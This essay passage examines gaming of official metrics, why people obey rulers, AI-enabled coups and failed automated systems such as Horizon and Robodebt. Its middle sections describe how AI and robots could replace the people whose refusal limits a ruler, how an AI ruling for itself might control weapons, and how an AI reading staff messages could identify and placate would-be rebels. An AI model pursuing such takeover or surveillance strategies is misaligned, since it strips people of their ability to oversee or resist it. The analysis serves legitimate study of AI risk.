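The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule of its part-time air monitors, so polluters can know which days the monitors will be off. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that at some sites with monitors that ran one day in three, fine-particle pollution averaged about 9% higher on the days off. Of the sites with worse air on days off, 18% would have gone from meeting the legal standard to failing it if the inspectors' estimate of the difference had been included. The inspectors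 found no proof of deliberate evasion at any particular site. They advised the agency to restrict access to the schedule and compare its readings with other measurements.

Randomness is an advantage here, although it counts as a weakness in the argument from error. But random checks deter people only if whoever carries them out reports honestly, and China's experience shows that officials may find it easier to win over the inspector than to reduce air pollution.

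A controller can also allow for gaming in advance. Suppose a ward qualifies for an extra nurse if it reports 100 admissions, and managers can inflate the figure by up to ten. If the system raises the threshold to 110, no ward with fewer than 100 real admissions can qualify. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models organisations that set high thresholds for this purpose. The higher threshold penalises honest managers, since one who truthfully reports 105 admissions no longer gets the extra nurse and has a new reason to inflate her figure next time.

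### When speed helps the controller

An AI system can revise its rules much faster than a ministry can. If managers need 30 days to find each new trick and the system blocks it in two days, they have a working trick about 6% of the time. If the system takes 30 days, they have one half the time. Speed is most useful when the system can recognise a trick from reliable evidence and block it without creating another. The advantage shrinks if managers use AI to search for tricks, as applicants used it to write letters.

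Fast retraining does harm when it treats people's reaction to the system's last decision as a lasting change. Suppose a clinic publishes a forecast, θ, of how many people will be waiting, and the true average is 10 − 1.2θ because patients avoid busy times. If the system starts at 5 and fully retrains after every session, its forecasts go 5, 4, 5.2, 3.8, 5.5, 3.4, and the swings keep growing. If it moves only halfway towards each new result, they go 5, 4.5, 4.55 and settle there. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this for retraining in small steps, but only when people respond weakly enough.

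When ε is 1.2, every extra hour of overtime the system forecasts produces more than one extra hour of actual overtime, so smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. To stop it, the hospital would have to weaken the response to the forecast, for example by capping overtime or by no longer basing next week's budget on this week's use.

Frequent corrections are also risky when people take time to respond. Suppose a ward overspends by £10,000 a week, and managers need three weeks to adjust to a new allocation. If the system cuts the allocation each week by half of the latest overspend, it will cut far too much before the first cut takes effect. Spending will swing to £12,500 below target, then £15,000 above it, and the swings will keep growing. If the system cuts by a quarter each week, the swings die out.

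Randomising between models is another way to reach stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a system can retrain repeatedly, then choose at random among the models it has trained, and be stable on average without any assumption about how people respond. But the system must first use each of those models to make real decisions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that earlier methods needed more and more deployments as the required precision increased, and looks for ways to manage with few. A hospital that sets its budget once a year would need 50 years to try 50 models, while a shopping website could try that many in a week.

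Rapid changes can also harm people who respond honestly. A ward that wants to shorten its waiting times may need six months to train staff and rearrange its clinics. If the system changes its target every week to stay ahead of people who game it, that work may never be rewarded, and a quick trick becomes the better choice. The system has to keep its rules stable for long enough to reward real improvement, even though this also gives people more time to game them.

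## Why people comply with a system's decisions

A ward manager who inflates her admissions figures still accepts that the budget system decides how many nurses she gets. If enough managers stopped accepting this, nobody would carry out the system's decisions, which would be a worse problem than bad data. Human rulers also depend on people who could ignore them, but most people obey most of the time.

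### Five accounts of obedience

David Hume thought it surprising that a few people could govern so many. In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), he reasoned that the governed are always physically stronger than their governors, so every government must depend on opinion. By opinion he meant people's beliefs about their own interests and about who has a right to rule. This applies even to tyrants. A Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to persuade his guards.

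In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people believe that someone has a right to rule. Traditional authority rests on long custom, charismatic authority on a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, and legal authority on rules that put a person in office. A hospital's budget system has no long custom behind it and probably little charisma, but it could have legal authority if the board appointed it properly. Staff who obey the system because the board appointed it would have no reason to continue once the board cancels the appointment.

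Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company in New Jersey, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. She will accept it if she understands it, thinks it consistent with the organisation's purpose and with her own interests, and is able to carry it out. Barnard also observed that people have a **zone of indifference**, a range of orders they follow without asking whether they should. A nurse who moves to another ward for the afternoon because she is listed there on the rota is probably acting within hers.

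The philosopher John Searle argues in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that offices, like money, exist only because people recognise them. A judge can send someone to prison because people treat her as a judge, just as people can buy things with a banknote because others treat it as money. Recognition doesn't require approval, so someone who despises a judge may still recognise her as one.

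Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned these ideas into a strategy. If rulers depend on cooperation, people can bring them down by withdrawing it, and *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) lists 198 ways to do so. One of Sharp's examples is the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, when rebel troops occupied Berlin and the elected government fled. Workers held a general strike, many civil servants refused to serve the new rulers, and the central bank would not give them money. The putsch collapsed within days.

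These accounts support a short argument:

1. An institution acts through people.
2. Those people can refuse to act.
3. Whoever controls an institution therefore keeps control only while enough of them comply.

The conclusion applies to human and AI rulers alike, however accurate their decisions are. This limit would be weaker if nobody had a moral objection to the ruler, but it wouldn't disappear, because by Barnard's conditions people also fail to carry out orders that they can't understand or lack the means to follow.

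### Obeying a ruler nobody likes

Far fewer people may refuse to obey a ruler than the ruler's unpopularity suggests. Sharp acknowledged that people obey out of habit, fear and self-interest as well as moral duty. A nurse who thinks the budget system is a disgrace may still follow its rota because she needs her salary, or because she has followed a rota every week for 20 years.

People also comply because they expect everybody else to. A manager who ignores her allocation risks her job if she acts alone, but very little if a hundred managers do it together. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) analysed this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Suppose a hospital has 100 managers, and each will defy the system once a certain number of others have. The first will defy it even if nobody else has, the second will once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to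 99. The first manager's refusal leads the second to refuse, those two refusals lead the third to refuse, and eventually all 100 have refused.

Now suppose the manager who needed one other person to refuse first needs two instead. The first manager refuses, nobody joins her, and the other 99 keep obeying the system. The two groups of managers are almost equally discontented, so the board could not tell from a survey of staff morale which group it had.

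This helps explain why unpopular rulers can last for decades and then fall within weeks. These collapses are hard to predict, especially when people hide their views from the ruler. An AI system that could read the staff's messages might have an advantage, because it could identify the few managers most likely to start a revolt and give them what they want.

Organised refusal to cooperate can remove a ruler, but even large movements often fail. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win a territory's independence. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded after 2010. These figures also leave out the many discontented populations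 that never organise a campaign.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

A ruler can avoid refusal by relying on fewer people. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the government kept a reduced schedule of flights going with supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff.

AI could make such replacement much easier. Like the gradual disempowerment argument, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems and robots could do all those jobs, and their makers built them to be loyal to one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anybody. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have little effect, and the ruler could replace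 even the allies who had helped with the coup.

Forethought focuses mainly on human leaders, but its reasoning also applies to an AI system that rules for itself. If copies of the system controlled the weapons, it would not need human guards, who could refuse orders.

A simple calculation shows how quickly people's leverage might decline. Suppose an institution needs a share *m* of its work done in order to function, and machines do a share *a*. If all the work is interchangeable, the share of the remaining staff who must comply is

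(*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

For a hospital that needs 80% of its work done:

| Work done by machines | Remaining staff who must comply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

Automating the first half of the work only modestly reduces the staff's leverage, but automating the next 30 percentage points eliminates it, so people might not notice how much they are losing until late in the process.

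Some kinds of work can't substitute for others, which can help either the people resisting a system or those using it to take control. If machines did 80% of a hospital's work but no anaesthesia, a few anaesthetists could still stop every operation. But a ruler attempting a coup may need to automate much less than 80% of an army's work. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a state, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene.

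The scenario requires AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as military planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Until then, the people a ruler wants to replace can still refuse to help replace themselves. They might not refuse, because each step would look like an ordinary saving, and armies that fear their rivals might automate in a hurry.

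AI subordinates could also refuse orders. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to obey the law and not to assist with coups, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. If these measures worked, a ruler would still need cooperation, but from the AI systems and whoever trains them. Forethought admits that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be able to get these safeguards removed.

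### Do people obey machines?

For now, an AI manager has to work through human staff, and experiments suggest that their reaction depends on its instructions. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues report a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse where either a machine or a person gave workers their lists of goods to collect. Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their lists were more than 15% more productive and considered the process fairer, perhaps because a person could give the easy lists to friends.

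People are less comfortable being judged by an algorithm than by a person. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to imagine management decisions. Participants trusted an algorithm about as much as a person to assign or schedule work, but thought it less fair and less trustworthy at hiring and evaluating employees. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI ones. But an AI judge that gave people a hearing, or explained its decisions clearly, could seem as fair as a human judge who did neither.

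In both studies people gave opinions about imaginary cases, which may not predict what they would do. Derek Cormier, Gem Newman and colleagues (2013) tested obedience directly in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* Volunteers renamed computer files by hand, an extremely dull job, and either a person or a knee-high humanoid robot urged them to continue whenever they wanted to stop. Of the 14 people with a human supervisor, 12 carried on to the end, compared with six of the 13 with the robot. The groups were tiny, but it is striking that nearly half obeyed a robot that had no power over them.

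Experienced officials can be harder to direct. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a statistical risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the proportion of defendants released rose only slightly and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Because habit favours whoever is already in charge, officials can resist a new AI system without organising, though habit might protect the same system after it has been in place for 20 years.

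### After a visible mistake

A mistake can damage trust in a machine more than trust in a person. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), reports experiments in which people chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's for outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model work were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform human forecasters. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same ones.

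This aversion isn't universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Their participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

People under pressure may also follow a machine they have seen fail. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving by the door they had come in through, although half had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. People might therefore obey an AI system during a crisis but stop afterwards, when they have time to consider what went wrong.

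Giving people a little influence over a system's decisions seems to restore much of their willingness to rely on it. In a later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A budget system could exploit this by letting each manager move 2% of her allocation. The managers might then accept its authority more readily, even though it still decided the rest.

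### Diella, the minister without powers

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an animated woman in traditional dress, as the country's minister for artificial intelligence. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama promised Diella would decide all public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the parliamentary session after 25 minutes.

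There is little sign that Diella ever made those decisions. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes a computing expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The article also covers a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice were used for Diella. She had agreed to their use in a website chatbot for a year, and learned that they were being used for a minister when she watched the announcement at home.

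The state agency that built and runs Diella then came under investigation for corruption. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. By then Rama's promise was only that Diella would "eventually help" to monitor purchases and evaluate bids, and the government had still not fully explained how. Charter 97 (2026) mentions a German think tank's finding that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

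On 8 October 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected by a majority a request from opposition members to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella. The court held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that the disputed wording could have a legal effect only on the prime minister (Epoka e Re, *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella*, 2026). In its full reasons, which followed on 9 November, the court described Diella as a program for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity and no ministry (Zëri, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions.

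The opposition lost its case, but the court agreed that Diella was not legally a minister. The decrees remain in force, and Diella still appears in public. By mid-November it had presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*.

People kept the power throughout. Rama gave Diella its title and is legally responsible for it. The agency's staff operate it, and officials still run the tenders. Diella's technology comes from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*), so foreign suppliers may have some influence too. In Searle's terms, the government declared an office, but the court did not recognise any powers attached to it. By contrast, the hospital's purchasing software has no title but can stop a ward manager from buying dressings.

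We can learn almost nothing from Diella about whether officials would obey an AI minister, because it apparently never gave them an order to accept or refuse. If it begins to score bids, whoever chooses the scoring criteria will hold much of the power, and anyone who wants to rig a tender will have a reason to approach that person.

### Good on average but hard to obey

People could stop complying with an AI system that has real powers just because its decisions are erratic. Suppose ward managers have a zone of indifference in which they tolerate any budget up to 10% smaller than they think they need, and they refuse to work with anything lower. One budget system gives them 5% too little on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Another gives them exactly what they think they need on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the amounts follow a normal distribution,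 the steady system goes below the limit 0.6% of the time and the erratic one 16% of the time. With 40 wards and monthly budgets, the steady system provokes about one refusal every four months and the erratic system about six every month.

The erratic system is more generous on average, but a manager sees only her own 12 budgets a year, so the average matters little to her. If six managers refuse in the same month, that may also be enough for more cautious colleagues to join them, as in Granovetter's model.

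People also find it hard to obey a ruler whose demands keep changing. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who first decides every case separately, with no pattern that anyone can find. Rex's later attempts at a legal code are incomprehensible, contradictory or impossible to comply with, and he revises the last one so often that his subjects can't keep up. Fuller concluded that Rex had failed to make law at all, because even willing subjects could not follow his rules.

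The psychologist Stanley Milgram found something similar in his obedience experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage. In another version, there were two experimenters, and partway through one ordered the volunteer to continue while the other ordered him to stop. Of the 20 volunteers, 18 stopped at exactly that point, one had already stopped, and one gave a single further shock. Some of Milgram's volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact rates are uncertain. A budget system that approves a scanner on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday similarly gives a manager conflicting orders, though from a single source, so she can follow the one she prefers and claim to be obeying.

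Unpredictable results don't always reduce compliance. New York City allocates affordable flats by lottery, and applicants accept the random results because they know the rules in advance and the rules are the same for everybody. Fear can also keep people compliant, even when the system is unfair. Stalin's police arrested many people who had obeyed every order, but the terror made it dangerous to discuss resistance, so few people could organise it.

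A hospital can't frighten its staff in that way, because they can resign. Its budget system could keep more of them cooperating if it gave the same answer to the same request, explained its decisions and never set a ward's budget more than 10% below what the ward's manager thinks she needs. But that last rule would prevent larger cuts even when a ward was wasting money, and managers would soon learn to exaggerate what they need.

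## Faulty official systems that kept their authority

The fourth premise of the argument from error is that uncorrected errors end a system's control. Public bodies in Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan unintentionally tested a similar claim when they used automated systems to help decide who owed them money. All four pursued innocent people for years.

Three of these systems followed fixed rules, and only the Dutch one included a model that had learned from data. Officials held the power throughout. They chose to use the software, chose to believe it and punished the people it pointed to. The cases are good evidence of how institutions treat a machine's errors, but not of how an AI system with power of its own would behave.

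### Horizon and the missing money

Most British post offices are small shops whose owners, known as postmasters, work under contract to the state-owned Post Office. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss and usually demanded that she repay it.

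Some of the losses existed only in the software. At Dalmellington in Scotland, a postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 to another branch when her screen froze. She pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and her accounts came out £24,000 short. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 alleged faults, a few of which could not affect branch accounts. The Dalmellington fault had effects from 2010 to 2015, and the Callendar Square fault, named after a branch in Falkirk, had effects from 2000 to 2010.

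Horizon was probably right most of the time. The Post Office has about 11,500 branches, which would produce about 2.8 million sets of monthly accounts in 20 years. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. If each had three false monthly accounts, which is a guess, 99% of all the accounts would still have been correct. The Post Office's barrister suggested in court that a postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a fault in Horizon. The judge disagreed, but managers who looked only at the overall figures could have believed something similar.

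According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they received it. The Post Office still used Horizon's figures to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 until autumn 2013, and other authorities did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people. Some went to prison, and others lost their businesses or went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The Inquiry considers a connection a real possibility but does not find that there was one in every case.

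The complaints did not expose the faults, even though they came from people who had counted the cash. The 2019 judgment in a case that about 555 claimants brought against the Post Office, republished by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), explains why. A postmaster named Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that £2,000 vanished when he moved it between two terminals. The Post Office answered that this could not have happened if he had followed the procedure. Fujitsu's engineers sometimes concluded that the user was not to blame and then closed the case under a misleading code. One engineer wrote in 2006 that a bug had "been around for years".

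Horizon also kept detailed audit data that could have settled many disputes. The Post Office often did not consult the data, and internal documents suggest that Fujitsu's charges for supplying it may have been one reason. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

### Who had to prove what

English law made Horizon harder to challenge. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that prosecutors who relied on a computer's records once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't. Postmasters could in principle challenge that presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence they needed.

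In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and left the accused to prove otherwise, while withholding what it knew about the system's faults. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

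Guilty pleas added to this apparent confirmation. The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to admit false accounting, since a conviction for theft would probably mean immediate imprisonment. A postmaster who had signed off accounts she couldn't explain might take that advice even if she had stolen nothing. More than nine in ten prosecutions ended in conviction, which made the software look reliable, but the rate was partly due to defendants' fear of prison.

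In January 2025 the ministry asked whether the presumption should change. One response, from the research project Probable Futures, argued that prosecutors should have to prove that software is reliable, and should acknowledge errors by probabilistic technology as evidence that may help the defence. The presumption fits such technology badly, because a language model can work exactly as its developers intended and still give a wrong answer. Even proof that the model was working properly would not establish that its output was true.

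### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight and reduces it when a recipient earns more. From 2015 the government looked for overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match, it asked the recipient to explain. If she couldn't, the system divided her annual income by 26 and assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight. Australians called the scheme Robodebt.

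Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose also that the benefit stops once earnings reach A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no earnings for the 13 fortnights in which she claims. Averaging her A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so on this calculation she was never entitled to the benefit and owes 13 × A$500 = A$6,500.

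Averaging gets the recipient's total earnings for the year exactly right but the figure for every fortnight wrong. The errors favour the government, because averaging moves earnings from the months when she had a job into the months when she was claiming. Repeating the calculation gives the same wrong figures. The social security expert Peter Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that specialists had long known that many recipients' earnings varied during the year.

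Officials checking cases by hand had pursued about 20,000 a year. By the end of 2016, the Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. It reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before. In four and a half years, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). The New Daily (2023) reported that 381,000 people paid more than A$750 million of that.

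It is hard to give a single error rate. Averaging gave the right answer for people with steady earnings, and some recipients had been overpaid. About one in five people who received an early letter turned out to owe nothing, but that figure leaves out people who paid because they couldn't find their payslips. Every debt based only on averaging was legally invalid.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal that heard appeals against benefit decisions later ruled against averaging in numerous cases, and several oversight bodies investigated, yet the scheme continued. A ruling in one person's favour cancelled that person's debt but left the method in place for everyone else. The official inquiry,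 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that a new tribunal publish its important first-level decisions and that the benefits agency bring significant cases to senior officials' attention.

The government stopped basing debts solely on averages in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. The court declared such a debt unlawful that month. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and to another A$475 million in 2025. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, as quoted in InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

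### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't match, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't give a satisfactory answer in time, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without an official reviewing the case. One of its methods spread earnings evenly across a three-month quarter, which creates false overlaps between earnings and benefits, as Robodebt's averaging did. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest.

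Michigan later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that its MiDAS software had made alone and reversed 93% of them. It also reversed 44% of a larger group of findings involving staff. Staff involvement may not explain the difference, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but the 44% reversal rate suggests that many staff simply accepted the software's findings. In all, the state's unemployment agency falsely accused roughly 40,000 people. It stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court, but kept using MiDAS to process claims.

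From about 2005 until 2019, the Dutch tax authority pursued parents it suspected of cheating on childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but received no reasons for those scores.

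Much of the harm came from a rule made by people. A parent who couldn't document a small part of her costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The rule makes an error rate hard to define, because a parent might have made a €200 mistake and received a demand for €20,000. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The Dutch ombudsman criticised the tax authority's conduct in 2017, and a lawyer inside the authority warned the same year that it had acted unlawfully. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

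### Errors that somebody else pays for

A company that loses $440 million through its own trading software has a strong reason to switch it off. The Post Office had no such reason to switch off Horizon, because it treated the false losses the system reported as debts owed by postmasters. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. In all four cases, the people harmed by the errors had little money, little access to the records and no say over the software.

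The postmasters were also isolated from one another. Each could see only their own accounts, and many remember the Post Office telling them that nobody else had the problem. This kept them from learning how many others might refuse to pay. Their campaign group dates from 2009, ten years after the system launched. People harmed by the same bias can organise against it only if they know that others are harmed too.

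Sometimes the errors brought in money. Michigan's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. The expectation of savings can also keep a faulty system in place. Australian ministers hoped Robodebt would save billions, and officials who had promised the savings had a strong reason not to ask whether they were real. By the Royal Commission's count, Robodebt saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

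### The cost of leaving

Even before an institution depends on a system, the difficulty of leaving it determines how many errors the operator will put up with.

Suppose a hospital's billing system makes errors that cost patients £5 million a year. Replacing it would cost £12 million once, including staff training and several months of running both systems. The new system would make no such errors and would cost the same to run. If the hospital itself pays a share *s* of the cost of the errors, it saves money over *T* years by leaving only when

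*s* × £5 million × *T* > £12 million

Over five years the comparison is:

| Share of the errors' cost that the hospital pays | Cost to the hospital of keeping the system | Cost of leaving | Cheaper for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% (it profits from them) | −£5 million | £12 million | Keep |
| 0% | £0 | £12 million | Keep |
| 10% | £2.5 million | £12 million | Keep |
| 48% | £12 million | £12 million | Equal |
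| 100% | £25 million | £12 million | Leave |

The hospital and its patients together would be £13 million better off with the new system. But unless the hospital pays at least 48% of the cost of errors, it would be financially better off keeping the old one.

A shorter planning period makes the result worse. A chief executive who expects to move on in two years would find it cheaper to keep the system even if the hospital paid for every error, since two years of errors cost only £10 million. The cost of leaving the system can also rise. If it reaches £30 million because the people who understand the old billing rules have retired, keeping the system would be cheaper even over five years, and making the hospital pay for every error would no longer give it enough reason to leave.

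Horizon shows how expensive replacing a system can be. *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a procurement notice, explains why the Post Office needed Fujitsu for another year, at a cost of £41 million. Horizon combines five systems, uses outdated versions of programming languages, and could not simply be handed to another supplier. Switching suppliers would mean paying for two systems at once and risking the loss of know-how. The contract was originally worth about £847 million and has grown to £2.479 billion.

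The Post Office had tried to build a replacement itself but gave up. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* put the cost of the new plan at £492 million, made up of £323 million for a company to take over services and £169 million for new software. According to a Post Office press release, the Post Office signed a contract in 2026 for the consulting firm Accenture to take over running Horizon, with Fujitsu staying on during the transition. The contract for the replacement software was still unsigned in mid-June, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). The £41 million can't be compared directly with the £492 million, which covers several years, but a board that decides one year at a time is likely to find another year of the old system cheaper than starting on the new one.

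The Post Office's dependence gave Fujitsu power. Minutes of a January 2017 executive meeting, which the 2019 judgment quotes, record that the Post Office did "not hold the power" in its negotiations with the company. An institution that depends on an AI system could likewise come under the control of the system's supplier rather than the AI itself.

### What finally stopped the errors

In all four cases, people outside the operator forced a change, though it was often only partial. The errors alone did not stop the software or exhaust its operator.

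| System | Wrongful accusations | Known warning | What stopped them | The software afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2000 to 2013 (prosecutions in England and Wales) | Before the 1999 launch | Exposure, followed by court rulings | Newer version still in use |
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | 2014 | A court case | Averaging abandoned |
| MiDAS | 2013 to 2015 | By early 2015 | A court case and exposure | Kept for other work |
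| Dutch childcare benefit | About 2005 to 2019 | By 2017 | Exposure | Risk model abandoned |

Courts had the clearest effect on Robodebt, where one ruling against the government threatened every debt of the same kind. But courts had also convicted the postmasters, and the highest Dutch administrative court approved the demands for full repayment until October 2019. A court can correct a machine's error only if somebody brings it the evidence, which is expensive. The claimants who beat the Post Office in 2019 won £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs.

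Exposing a system's faults led to action when it threatened politicians or prosecutors. The Post Office stopped its prosecutions in 2013 after outside investigators reported faults and a barrister warned it that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose what he knew. But hundreds of convictions stood for another decade. In January 2024 a television drama about the postmasters caused a public outcry, and within five months Parliament had passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

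Refusing to cooperate did little by itself. A postmaster who refused to pay could lose her contract, and an Australian who ignored a notice received a debt based on averaged income. No operator withdrew its system because it cost too much, although cost delayed Horizon's replacement.

These four cases are a one-sided sample, because faulty systems that are withdrawn within days don't get public inquiries. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set grades for school-leavers whose exams the government had cancelled. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students received their results on a Thursday, protested in the streets, and were given the teachers' grades by the following Monday. Everyone affected found out on the same morning, many had parents with influence, and the teachers' grades were available as a replacement at almost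 no cost.

The fourth premise therefore fails as a general rule. Errors end a system's authority when they start to hurt somebody who can remove it, and the Post Office avoided that for well over a decade. These cases only partly support the idea that an AI system could stay in charge despite its errors. Officials defended Horizon and Robodebt because the software served their purposes and its mistakes seldom hurt them. They might be much less willing to defend a system that took decisions away from them. On the other hand, all four reversals relied on courts, journalists or parliaments that the operator didn't control, and a system that also controlled those institutions would face fewer people able to remove it.

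### Newer cases with learned models

Learned models have a shorter record, but one American case is similar in several ways. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, whatever the patient's doctors advised. UnitedHealth denies that the model decides what it covers. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others, including breach of contract, go ahead.

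The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The first figure is not the model's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even so, if both figures are right, the insurer has to pay in only about two of every 1,000 cases it refuses. It would save money on the other 998 whether or not the refusals were correct. In the terms used for the hospital's billing system, *s* would be close to zero.

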